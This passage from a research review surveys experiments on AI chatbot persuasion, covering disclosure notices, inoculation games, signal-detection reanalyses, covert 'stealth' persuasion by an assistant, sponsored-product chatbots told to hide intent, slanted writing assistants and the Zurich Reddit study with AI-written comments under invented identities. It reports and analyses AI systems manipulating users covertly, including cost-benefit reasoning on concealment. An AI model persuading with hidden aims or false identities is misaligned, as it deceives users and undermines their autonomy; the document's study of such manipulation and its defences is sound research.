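Average anger stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 in all three groups, close to the minimum of 1. Under the intertwined model, anger and counterarguing should have risen together if the disclosure had worked mainly through reactance. Counterarguing clearly rose, while any rise in anger was small. This favours a cognitive explanation, in which people thought of more objections because they knew what the chatbot was doing.

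People's starting opinions are a weaker clue. Someone completely opposed to a policy scored about 2.1 points higher on counterarguing and about 0.8 points higher on anger than someone who completely supported it. A defensive reaction to the disclosure should have been strongest among opponents, since the chatbot was arguing against their views. But the disclosure did not raise anger or counterarguing significantly more among opponents than among supporters.

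There are several reasons not to treat the matter as settled. People who saw the disclosure were 0.15 points angrier than those who saw no notice, a difference that is statistically significant without correction for the number of comparisons in the trial. Participants may also be reluctant to admit that software made them angry. And the questions were about how they felt while chatting with their partner, so the answers could have missed resentment towards the campaign, which people did want to punish more after seeing the disclosure.

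The order of the questions is another problem, because participants rated the policy again before they answered the questions about anger and counterarguing. Someone who noticed that her rating had hardly changed might have concluded that she had been arguing back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that they can't establish a causal chain from these answers.

Even a purely cognitive response may be unreasonable. On the counterarguing scale, people report whether they looked for flaws, argued against the chatbot in their heads, and thought of contradicting information. Both a careful judge and a partisan who has already decided to reject whatever she hears would do all of these things, so we can't tell from the trial whether people discounted the right arguments.

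### A test that separates the two

A better experiment would vary the quality of the arguments as well as the warning. If people discount for good reasons, a warning should protect them from weak arguments more than from strong ones. The older forewarning studies did not find this pattern, but they could easily have missed it.

The comparison needs care because strong arguments usually persuade more to begin with. Suppose they move unwarned people 12 points and weak ones move them 4. A warning that halves both effects removes 6 points from the strong arguments and 2 from the weak ones, so it would look as if warned people were especially hostile to good arguments. Researchers can avoid this by choosing arguments that persuade unwarned readers equally, even though experts rate half of them as strong and half as weak. The possible results might then look like this:

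| | Movement after strong arguments | Movement after weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 10 |
| Warning makes people more discerning | 8 | 2 |
| Warning makes people discount everything | 5 | 5 |
| Warning makes people rebel | −1 | −1 |

The third row is ambiguous. People might discount everything by half out of irritation, or because they can't judge the arguments and have sensibly decided to trust the speaker less. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could vary the chatbot's reported reliability separately from how much pressure it applies. Some participants would learn that fact-checkers had found one in 20 of its claims false, and others one in three. In each group, the chatbot would tell half the people that they must accept its conclusion and the other half that they are free to disagree. Reasoned discounting should vary with the error rate and reactance with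 the tone, although a pushy tone might also be slight evidence of bad faith.

Studies should compare responses to true and false claims separately from responses to strong and weak arguments, because a false claim can make an argument look strong. If warned people reject true and false claims equally, they may just have no way to tell them apart. Studies should therefore either include some false claims that an attentive reader could catch, such as shares of a budget that add up to 130 percent, or give all participants a search engine and time to use it.

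The British data could provide a first look, because the accuracy of the chatbot's claims ranged from 83.5 to 99.3 percent across the 60 policies. But with about eight people per policy in each group, the estimate would be very rough. If answers varied as much as they did in the British trial, a new experiment would need only about 500 people in each of the four combinations of warning and argument strength to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between how much a warning reduces the effect of weak arguments and how much it reduces the effect of strong ones. In the table's second row, that difference is 6 points.

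## Testing whether training builds lasting resistance

A warning or notice covers one conversation. Persuasive AI would lose its influence only if people's resistance lasted beyond that conversation and carried over to chatbots and subjects that nobody had warned them about. Psychologists have tried to build this kind of resistance since the early 1960s, when William McGuire proposed that people could be vaccinated against persuasion.

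### McGuire's theory

McGuire was interested in beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He expected these beliefs to be easy to overturn, even though they look secure. Someone who has never heard a case against brushing has never needed an answer to one, just as someone raised in a germ-free room has never needed antibodies.

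*Inoculation* provides the missing exposure in a small dose. In theory, it works like this:

1. The person learns that her belief may come under attack, which gives her a reason to prepare. McGuire called this *threat*.
2. She meets a weak version of the attack, for example a brief claim that brushing wears down enamel.
3. She reads a refutation of it, or writes one herself.
4. Having seen one objection fail, she thinks of others and practises answering them, so she is readier for arguments she hasn't met.

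*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the treatment as having two parts, a forewarning and a refutation in advance. The warnings in the older forewarning experiments and in the chatbot trials contained no refutation.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the theory on students in 1961. Some students received additional reasons for a health truism, while others received objections to it along with refutations. In a later session, they read a strong attack on the truism. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged about 12.6 without an attack and 6.6 after an attack with no preparation. Students who had received supporting reasons averaged a little over 7 after the attack, while those who had received refutations averaged 10.3, so the refutations prevented about three-fifths of the drop.

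Practice helped less than the theory might suggest. Students who read a refutation resisted better than those who had to write their own, perhaps because they had little experience of defending a truism. In 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis found that refutations and supporting reasons both worked better if students knew an attack was coming. The warning made the most difference to students who had received only supporting reasons, which would make sense if people pay little attention to such reasons until they expect to need them.

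John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. On average, inoculated people resisted persuasion 0.43 standard deviations better than untreated people. Wood and Quinn found a similar effect, 0.38, for warnings alone, but the two figures come from different experiments, so we can't tell from them how much refutation adds to a warning.

Banas and Rains also found that inoculation worked about equally well whether the attack used arguments the training had refuted or new ones. Inoculation theory predicted that resistance would grow for a while after training, as people practised, and then fade. They found no significant pattern like this, but they were comparing different studies, which is a poor way to trace how resistance changes over time.

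Protection may also spread to topics that the training did not cover. *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested three such topics, and on two of them, attacks changed inoculated people's attitudes less than a control group's. Counterarguing seemed to be the main reason.

### From claims to tactics

To refute an argument in advance, a trainer has to know what the persuader will say. This is possible for a narrow topic like toothbrushing, but not for a chatbot that can argue about anything. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues therefore began to inoculate people against tactics rather than individual arguments, because tactics are fewer and change less often.

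In the online game *Bad News*, the player creates fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, list the six tactics players practise: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute version about COVID-19, covers three tactics.

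Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first large test in 2019. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items before and after the game. Ratings of each of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true items fell by at most 0.04. But all the players had chosen to play and to answer the questions, they rated the same items twice, and there was no control group. Later experiments compared players with people who played *Tetris* or did nothing.

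Short videos can reach people who would never play such a game. In 2022, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues reported a field test of 90-second videos shown as YouTube ads. The videos gave harmless examples of tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, reports that the campaign reached about 5.4 million users at about 5 cents per view. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which tactic a headline used. The share who answered correctly was about 5 percentage points higher than in a control group. That is about one extra correct answer for every 20 viewers, at a cost of about $1.

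That is cheap, but viewers could tell from the question that there was a tactic to find. Spotting one unprompted in the middle of a conversation is harder. The question was also about a manipulative headline, so the answers can't show whether the videos made people see manipulation in honest headlines.

### How quickly the effect fades

In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Rakoen Maertens and colleagues tested players of *Bad News* at regular intervals and found that they still rated fake news as less reliable three months after playing. In a second experiment without the regular tests, the effect faded and was no longer statistically significant after two months. The tests probably served as practice, so the three-month result may apply only to people who keep practising. In the data from these experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed,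 each group had at most 60 people, too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

Forgetting seems to be the main problem. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research in which people's memory of the training predicted their later resistance better than their motivation did. Reminders helped somewhat. People who received one after a text-based inoculation were still protected after 30 days, but their advantage over people without a reminder was not statistically significant.

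### More discerning or more suspicious

Even if the effect lasted, it might not be the one trainers want. Suppose a reader judges 100 true and 100 false headlines before training. Training could then change her answers in at least two ways.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | 70% |
| After, if she is more suspicious | 60 | 20 | 70% |
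| After, if she is more discerning | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Both kinds of training halve a reader's belief in false headlines, so a researcher who asks only about false headlines will report the same success for each. But the training that makes her suspicious doesn't make her right more often.

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two changes. Imagine that every headline seems plausible to the reader to some degree, and that she believes those above a threshold. If she becomes more suspicious, she raises the threshold. If she becomes more discerning, true and false headlines move further apart in how plausible they seem to her. When plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of headline, the distance between them is

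d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. Before training, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. For the suspicious reader, it is 0.25 − (−0.84), which is also 1.09. For the discerning reader, it rises to 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

Belief in false headlines can fall by more than belief in true ones even if the reader is no better at telling them apart. Suppose a reader believes 95 of 100 true headlines and 50 of 100 false ones. If she raises her threshold by half a standard deviation, she will believe 87 true ones and 31 false ones. She now believes 19 fewer false headlines and only 8 fewer true ones, yet d′ hasn't changed. Her belief in true headlines falls less because most of them were well above her threshold to begin with.

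Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They measured discernment as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more believable than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This measure doesn't assume bell-curve distributions. Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean people are more willing to call any item false. The table shows some of the results.

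| Experiment | Group | Discernment, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden 2019 | 13,564 players | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues 2020 | 96 players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| | 102 controls | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues 2021, first experiment | 58 players | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| | 60 controls | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
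| Basol and colleagues 2021, second study (*Go Viral!*) | 151 players | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| | 235 controls | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Players became clearly more suspicious in every experiment in the table, but their discernment hardly changed. It rose by 0.03 after *Go Viral!*, but the control group's rose by 0.02, perhaps because people do better on a second test. The 2019 players' discernment also improved slightly, but Roozenbeek and van der Linden wrote the false items to illustrate tactics from the game and took the true ones from real news, so players may have learned to recognise that kind of item.

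Gullibility doesn't seem to be people's usual mistake, so making them more suspicious may not help. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. It found that people told true news from false fairly well, and were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

How suspicion affects accuracy also depends on how many headlines are true. If 90 percent are true, the suspicious reader in the first example makes 38 mistakes per 100 headlines, compared with 22 before her training. If 90 percent are false, she makes 22 mistakes, compared with 38 before. Suspicion is therefore a sensible response to a source that mostly misleads, but it becomes a problem when training aimed at dishonest sources makes people doubt honest ones as well.

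### The replies

The largest reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by van der Linden, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, but he also describes a second study that collected new data and whose findings agreed with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham.

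An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also supports inoculation. It found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information as more credible (by 0.20), and general suspicion can't produce both effects. But inoculation did not reliably reduce people's intention to share misinformation.

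*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* analyzes data on 30,530 individuals in 30 experiments and reaches the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training made people readier to call information false but no better at telling true from false. ("Prebunking" means inoculation and similar methods used before people see the misinformation.) The conflict with the meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues might come from the choice of experiments, which determines how closely the true and false items resembled each other. Neither the basic method nor a lack of data explains it, since both meta-analyses used signal detection theory and had samples of similar size.

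Until someone explains the disagreement, the safer conclusion is only that inoculation makes people believe fewer false items soon afterwards. It may or may not reduce their belief in true ones.

In the less favourable meta-analysis, paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment without making them more suspicious, so they must already have been able to do better but hadn't made the effort. People with a real stake in what a chatbot tells them might judge it better than participants in a typical experiment, even without training.

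Inoculation may also be too weak for a long series of misleading messages. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, six brief inoculations gave people almost no protection against real examples of climate disinformation. One, which encouraged people to think about accuracy, slightly improved their judgement of false statements that favoured delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations), but not their judgement of true statements or of false statements that supported action.

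### Training people to resist AI

Komissarov argues that courses on AI should let students experience its failures, such as an invented citation or flattering agreement, because being told about them isn't enough, but describes this use of inoculation as untested. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing it in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, for which they built a 15-minute game called LLMimic.

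The player acts as a language model in training. She first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally chooses between pairs of answers to earn a reward. During these stages, she produces persuasive messages about losing weight and sees how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. So the game explains where a chatbot's answers come from and gives her some practice with its tactics.

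Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to play LLMimic or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then met one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting some hotels as "featured". The researchers counted a person as persuaded if they agreed to give money or chose a promoted hotel.

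The game reduced the odds of success by 42 percent, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 65 percent. The proportion of people persuaded falls by less than the odds do. If a chatbot persuades half of its untrained users, the odds are 1 to 1. Training would lower them to 0.58 to 1, so the chatbot would still persuade 37 percent of trained users.

The interval is wide and almost includes no effect. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands, and Fan and colleagues did not test them again later. The game raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not explain who resisted, so it isn't clear which part of the game worked.

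Success rates fell for the charity as well as for the chatbot with no cause, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build general resistance. They also see signs of discernment, because trained people rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained people did (6.17 versus 5.31 out of 7). But that chatbot was promoting hotels with an undisclosed preference, and trained people also found it more persuasive, so their higher ratings aren't obviously a sign of better judgement.

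### Pointing out tactics during the chat

An interface can identify tactics as they appear, so people don't have to rely on memory. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested such an interface with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards risky investments.

After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure used in the latest reply. From then on, each reply that used such a tactic had a small tag identifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on a tagged reply to see the phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

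People without these disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points. This 78 percent reduction is larger than any in the trials of one-off notices. As in those trials, some of the movement may have been drift, because people discussed statements they had rated among the lowest. If 2 points in each group were drift, the true reduction would be 90 percent.

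Such an interface would be hard to build for a chatbot that doesn't disclose its tactics. The tags were accurate because the interface used the tactic and incentive that the chatbot recorded before writing each reply, which a real manipulator would not share. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with human annotators little more often than expected by chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so the text may not clearly show which tactic was used, even to an attentive reader.

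We also can't tell whether the interface helped people distinguish manipulative chatbots from honest ones, because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. A user who distrusted everything after the first notice would have scored very well. To test this, researchers would have to include honest chatbots and some false alarms. They would also need to remove the tags and test people again later, since an interface can protect users without teaching them anything.

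People in the disclosure group rarely confronted the chatbot. Fewer than 5 percent of their messages challenged its motives, and only 21 of 1,927 (1.1 percent) asked for sources or proof. About 40 percent contained no resistance. These counts include messages people sent before the first notice appeared. People had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show how many would have left given the choice.

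### When the facts are true

All of this training assumes that people can recognize a persuader by its tactics. In the British trial of disclosures, a chatbot instructed to argue from facts and evidence moved people 12.6 points, and about 96 percent of its claims were accurate. None of the six tactics in *Bad News* covers accurate claims that leave out the other side.

Learning to spot tactics could even make such a chatbot more persuasive. Suppose half the messages a trained reader sees are misleading, and that 60 percent of the misleading ones and 10 percent of the honest ones use a tactic she knows. Of every 130 messages without a known tactic, 40 are misleading, so when she finds none she can lower her estimate that a message is misleading from 50 to about 31 percent. But if a chatbot misleads only by choosing which facts to mention, it uses those tactics no more often than honest writers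 do. Her training would still lead her to trust its messages more when she finds no tactic, even though that is no longer evidence of honesty.

Getting better at telling true claims from false ones wouldn't help her either. If a chatbot makes ten true claims, someone who judges every claim correctly will believe all ten and may accept the one-sided picture they add up to. She needs some suspicion about what the chatbot has left out, which a test of individual headlines could count as bias. Whether that suspicion is a fault depends on whether she can reserve it for speakers who have a reason to leave things out.

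McGuire's original method may suit this problem better than the newer games. Someone who has heard the main arguments on both sides of a policy knows some of the facts that a one-sided chatbot will omit. A teacher can prepare people this way for a referendum, but not for every question they might ask an assistant.

Researchers could also treat omission as a tactic and train people to notice it. A lesson could present six true facts in favour of a policy, ask students for their opinion, and then reveal four facts against it. A month later, researchers could test the lesson with two chatbots that make only true claims, one balanced and one selective. If the lesson works, trained people should resist the selective chatbot more than untrained people do, but both groups should respond to the balanced one in the same way.

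Students would also need to learn what to ask for. A chatbot that selects its evidence can cite a genuine source for every claim, so asking it for proof achieves little. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 5.5 percent of users' messages asked for another perspective. Asking for one is more useful, but students would need to ask someone other than the persuader.

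## Testing whether a persuader gains by hiding its purpose

Because disclosures weaken a chatbot's influence, its operator has a reason to keep its purpose secret. One way is to have the chatbot discuss a sugar tax for ten minutes without mentioning that a campaign told it to support the tax. It can still use all its arguments, since only its instructions are hidden. The other way is to have it slip a remark about the tax into a conversation about dinner. This hides the attempt to persuade, but leaves room for only a sentence or two.

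In the British trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the same chatbot shifted people's views about twice as far when no notice disclosed its instructions. The estimated benefit of concealment was positive for all 60 policies, although the statistical model pulls the estimate for each policy towards the average. The gain from slipping remarks into a conversation is harder to measure, because the amount of argument changes along with the secrecy.

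### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The largest test of slipped-in remarks is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (November 2026). They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Fewer than one in 1,000 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, with payment for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

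- **Hidden persuasion** (1,422 people). For eight weeks, the assistant had instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **One open conversation** (632 people). These participants used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, they talked to a chatbot that argued against their view of UBI.
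- **Control** (1,106 people). These participants also used an ordinary assistant, and chatted about autumn in the final survey.

Velez and his colleagues chose UBI to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
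| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share on the chatbot's side of a $1,500-a-month proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the argument, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rated as "trying to persuade me", compared with control | +0.13 standard deviations | +1.55 standard deviations |
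| Rated as biased, compared with control | +0.12 standard deviations | +1.28 standard deviations |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion was only just statistically significant on the preregistered test, and the 1-point change on the $1,500 proposal could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to mention UBI. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of the hidden group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had not seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60 percent of the group had seen at least one mention. Without these changes, reaching that many people would have taken an estimated 11 more weeks.

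Most political subjects would give a persuader fewer openings than UBI did. On the researchers' platform, 1.8 percent of conversations were about economic problems, compared with 0.7 percent for the war in Iran, 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. Only 0.7 percent were about the midterm elections, which were weeks away. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

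Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Being in the hidden group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60 because some replies mentioned UBI without really arguing that side. If the instruction affected only people who heard the argument, its average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, which the researchers put at 0.068 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). That is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

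### What the tenfold gap measures

The hidden and open groups differed in several ways besides secrecy, and most of these differences favoured the open conversation. We therefore can't conclude that secrecy removes nine-tenths of a chatbot's influence.

The hidden arguments were about a quarter as long as the open ones. They also appeared in conversations about something else, so a user with an objection to UBI would have had to change the subject to get an answer. In the open conversation, people could raise objections and get a response from the chatbot.

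People in the open group also gave their opinion immediately after the conversation, while people in the hidden group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on people who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This suggests that some of the gap arose because the effect faded over time, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and people who talk about economics the day before a survey may be unusual.

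Length could account for much of the rest. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, 54 words would have about a quarter of the effect of 212, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to the estimates for people who heard the hidden argument. However, those people heard it in nearly three conversations on average, so the repeats seem to have added little. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

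Secrecy itself can explain little of these numbers, but we can't tell from them whether it helped or hurt. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group, whose assistant made the same brief remarks about UBI after telling users that it had instructions to do so. If the British result also applies to brief remarks, that group would have moved less than 0.034 standard deviations.

A pilot on the same platform avoided the shortage of openings by paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had secret instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further towards its position than the balanced one did. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. A secret slant can therefore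 have a clear effect once people are talking about the subject, though the researchers did not preregister this test or include a group that knew about the slant.

In the British trial, a long conversation with everything disclosed let the chatbot shift opinions by 6.3 points. That is about 0.25 standard deviations, or, as a rough comparison, seven times the effect of eight weeks of brief, hidden remarks. The true ratio could be quite different because the two studies used different issues and countries, and the British researchers measured opinions immediately and had no comparison group that received no argument. Still, a persuader that can get people to discuss an issue probably has more to gain from a long conversation with its purpose disclosed than from hidden remarks. Getting people to start such a conversation is difficult, as the low reply rates to political texts show.

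### How much a persuader can say unnoticed

Although the assistant's instructions were deliberately restrained, members of the hidden group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. But they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages, so there is no sign yet that they acted on their suspicion.

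Hiding the assistant's purpose did not clearly reduce the suspicion it aroused for a given amount of persuasion. For every 0.1 standard deviations of attitude change, the open conversation raised the rating for "trying to persuade me" by about 0.43 standard deviations, and the hidden remarks raised it by about 0.38. On these estimates, the hidden remarks aroused less suspicion mainly because they persuaded people less, though the figure for the hidden remarks is very uncertain because their effect on attitudes was so small.

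Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found something similar in a shopping experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored and promoted them in five ways. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias.

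| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with instructions to hide this | 40.7% | 9.5% |

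Twenty percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut its advantage over chance from 41 percentage points to 21 and roughly halved the detection score. The chatbot had as many chances to recommend a book as before, so here the instruction itself must have made the chatbot less persuasive.

Labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. This response seems much weaker than the one in the British trial, and it may be sensible. The sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, so they were no worse than the others, and a reader who took the chatbot's suggestion still got a book she had some reason to want. Unlike the British notice, the label also didn't say that the chatbot was concealing anything.

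Whether hiding is profitable depends on how much later business the shop loses when a customer becomes suspicious. Of every 1,000 customers, the chatbot with no instructions to hide its intent would get 612 to choose a sponsored book, and 223 would notice some bias. The chatbot that hid its intent would get 407 to choose one, and 146 would notice. Hiding therefore results in 205 fewer sponsored choices and 77 fewer suspicious customers. If the shop earns $1 per sponsored choice, hiding is worthwhile only when each additional suspicious customer would cost it more than about $2.66 in later business.

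An assistant that people use every day faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each remark from a cautious assistant moves an unsuspecting user by half a point and has a 5 percent chance of making her notice and leave. On average she hears 20 remarks before leaving, so she moves 10 points in total. A blunter assistant might move her 2 points with each remark but have a 25 percent chance of driving her away each time. She then hears four remarks on average and moves 8 points. The cautious assistant does slightly better, as long as the effects of its remarks add up. In the UBI experiment the effects did not seem to add up, so even the cautious assistant would move her much less than 10 points.

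Operators with many users can also be exposed by a few observant ones. If one user in 10,000 notices a slant and posts a screenshot, a chatbot with 100,000 users will have about ten screenshots posted. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and soon became the subject of a column in the *New York Times*. Velez and colleagues point out that instead of waiting for screenshots, auditors can regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. A slant would be harder to detect this way if a company applied it to only a few selected users.

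The assistant could mention UBI only when a conversation turned to money or jobs, whereas a bookshop's chatbot can start promoting a book as soon as a customer asks for one. The rarity of political conversation therefore doesn't protect users from hidden advertising, or from any persuader whose subject is the one they came to discuss. An operator could still try to make the UBI assistant more persuasive by training it to persuade, since the researchers changed only its instructions. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users.

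### Writing assistants that take a side

A writing assistant has a chance to influence its user in every sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Its suggestions favoured social media for half of this group and opposed it for the other half.

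People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in their posts. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves, so most of them had not just accepted whatever it offered. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the unfavourable one by 0.19, in opposite directions. The gap of about 0.4 between them can't come from just having an assistant, because both groups had one.

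Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those the assistant agreed with said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those it disagreed with. *Reactive Writers* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, suggests why. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed the idea it contained. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

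This persuader made its point throughout the task and aroused little suspicion, so the trade-off that limited the UBI assistant was much weaker. But that doesn't show that the slant worked because people missed it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were also unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some participants received a warning before they wrote or an explanation afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither helped and attitudes still shifted.

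If a warning makes no difference, the operator of a slanted writing assistant gains little from keeping the slant secret. This fits the finding that a general caution about bias did not reduce ChatGPT's influence on economic beliefs. The lack of effect might also be specific to writing, because a reader can discount an argument based on who made it, while someone who has just written the argument may treat it as her own opinion. A warning that named the assistant's side and its instructions might still work, as it did in conversation.

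### The Reddit experiment

All these participants had agreed to take part in research. In 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had tested AI on its users without asking them. Members post an opinion and invite others to change it. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta.

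*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the Zurich team's preliminary summary, describes comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. Language models wrote the comments, and a researcher read each one before it went up. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions: one used only the post itself, one also used guesses about the post author's age, politics and other characteristics, and one was trained on comments that had earned deltas. Their comments earned deltas 17, 18 and 9 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 3 percent for human comments.

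The experiment provides less evidence about hidden purposes than people commonly assume. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post, so everyone knew the comments were meant to change the author's mind. The researchers hid that the comments came from a machine, and some of the accounts used an invented human identity. No comparison group knew the comments were AI-written, so the results can't show how much the deception added. In the trials that tested AI labels directly, hiding a machine's identity sometimes helped persuasion, sometimes hurt it and often made no difference. An invented personal history might help much more, because readers may treat it as evidence.

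The comparison with humans also favors the AI. Users later deleted more than half of the posts, and the analysis covers only the 478 that remained. If every deleted post counted as a failure and the three versions were about equally common, the AI's overall success rate would be around 7 percent. The human figure includes every direct reply, however hasty, while the AI chose the best of 16 drafts for each post. Even so, the version that used only the post did better than about 98 percent of regular commenters. The researchers also report that nobody on the forum said they suspected AI had written the comments, although some people may have wondered.

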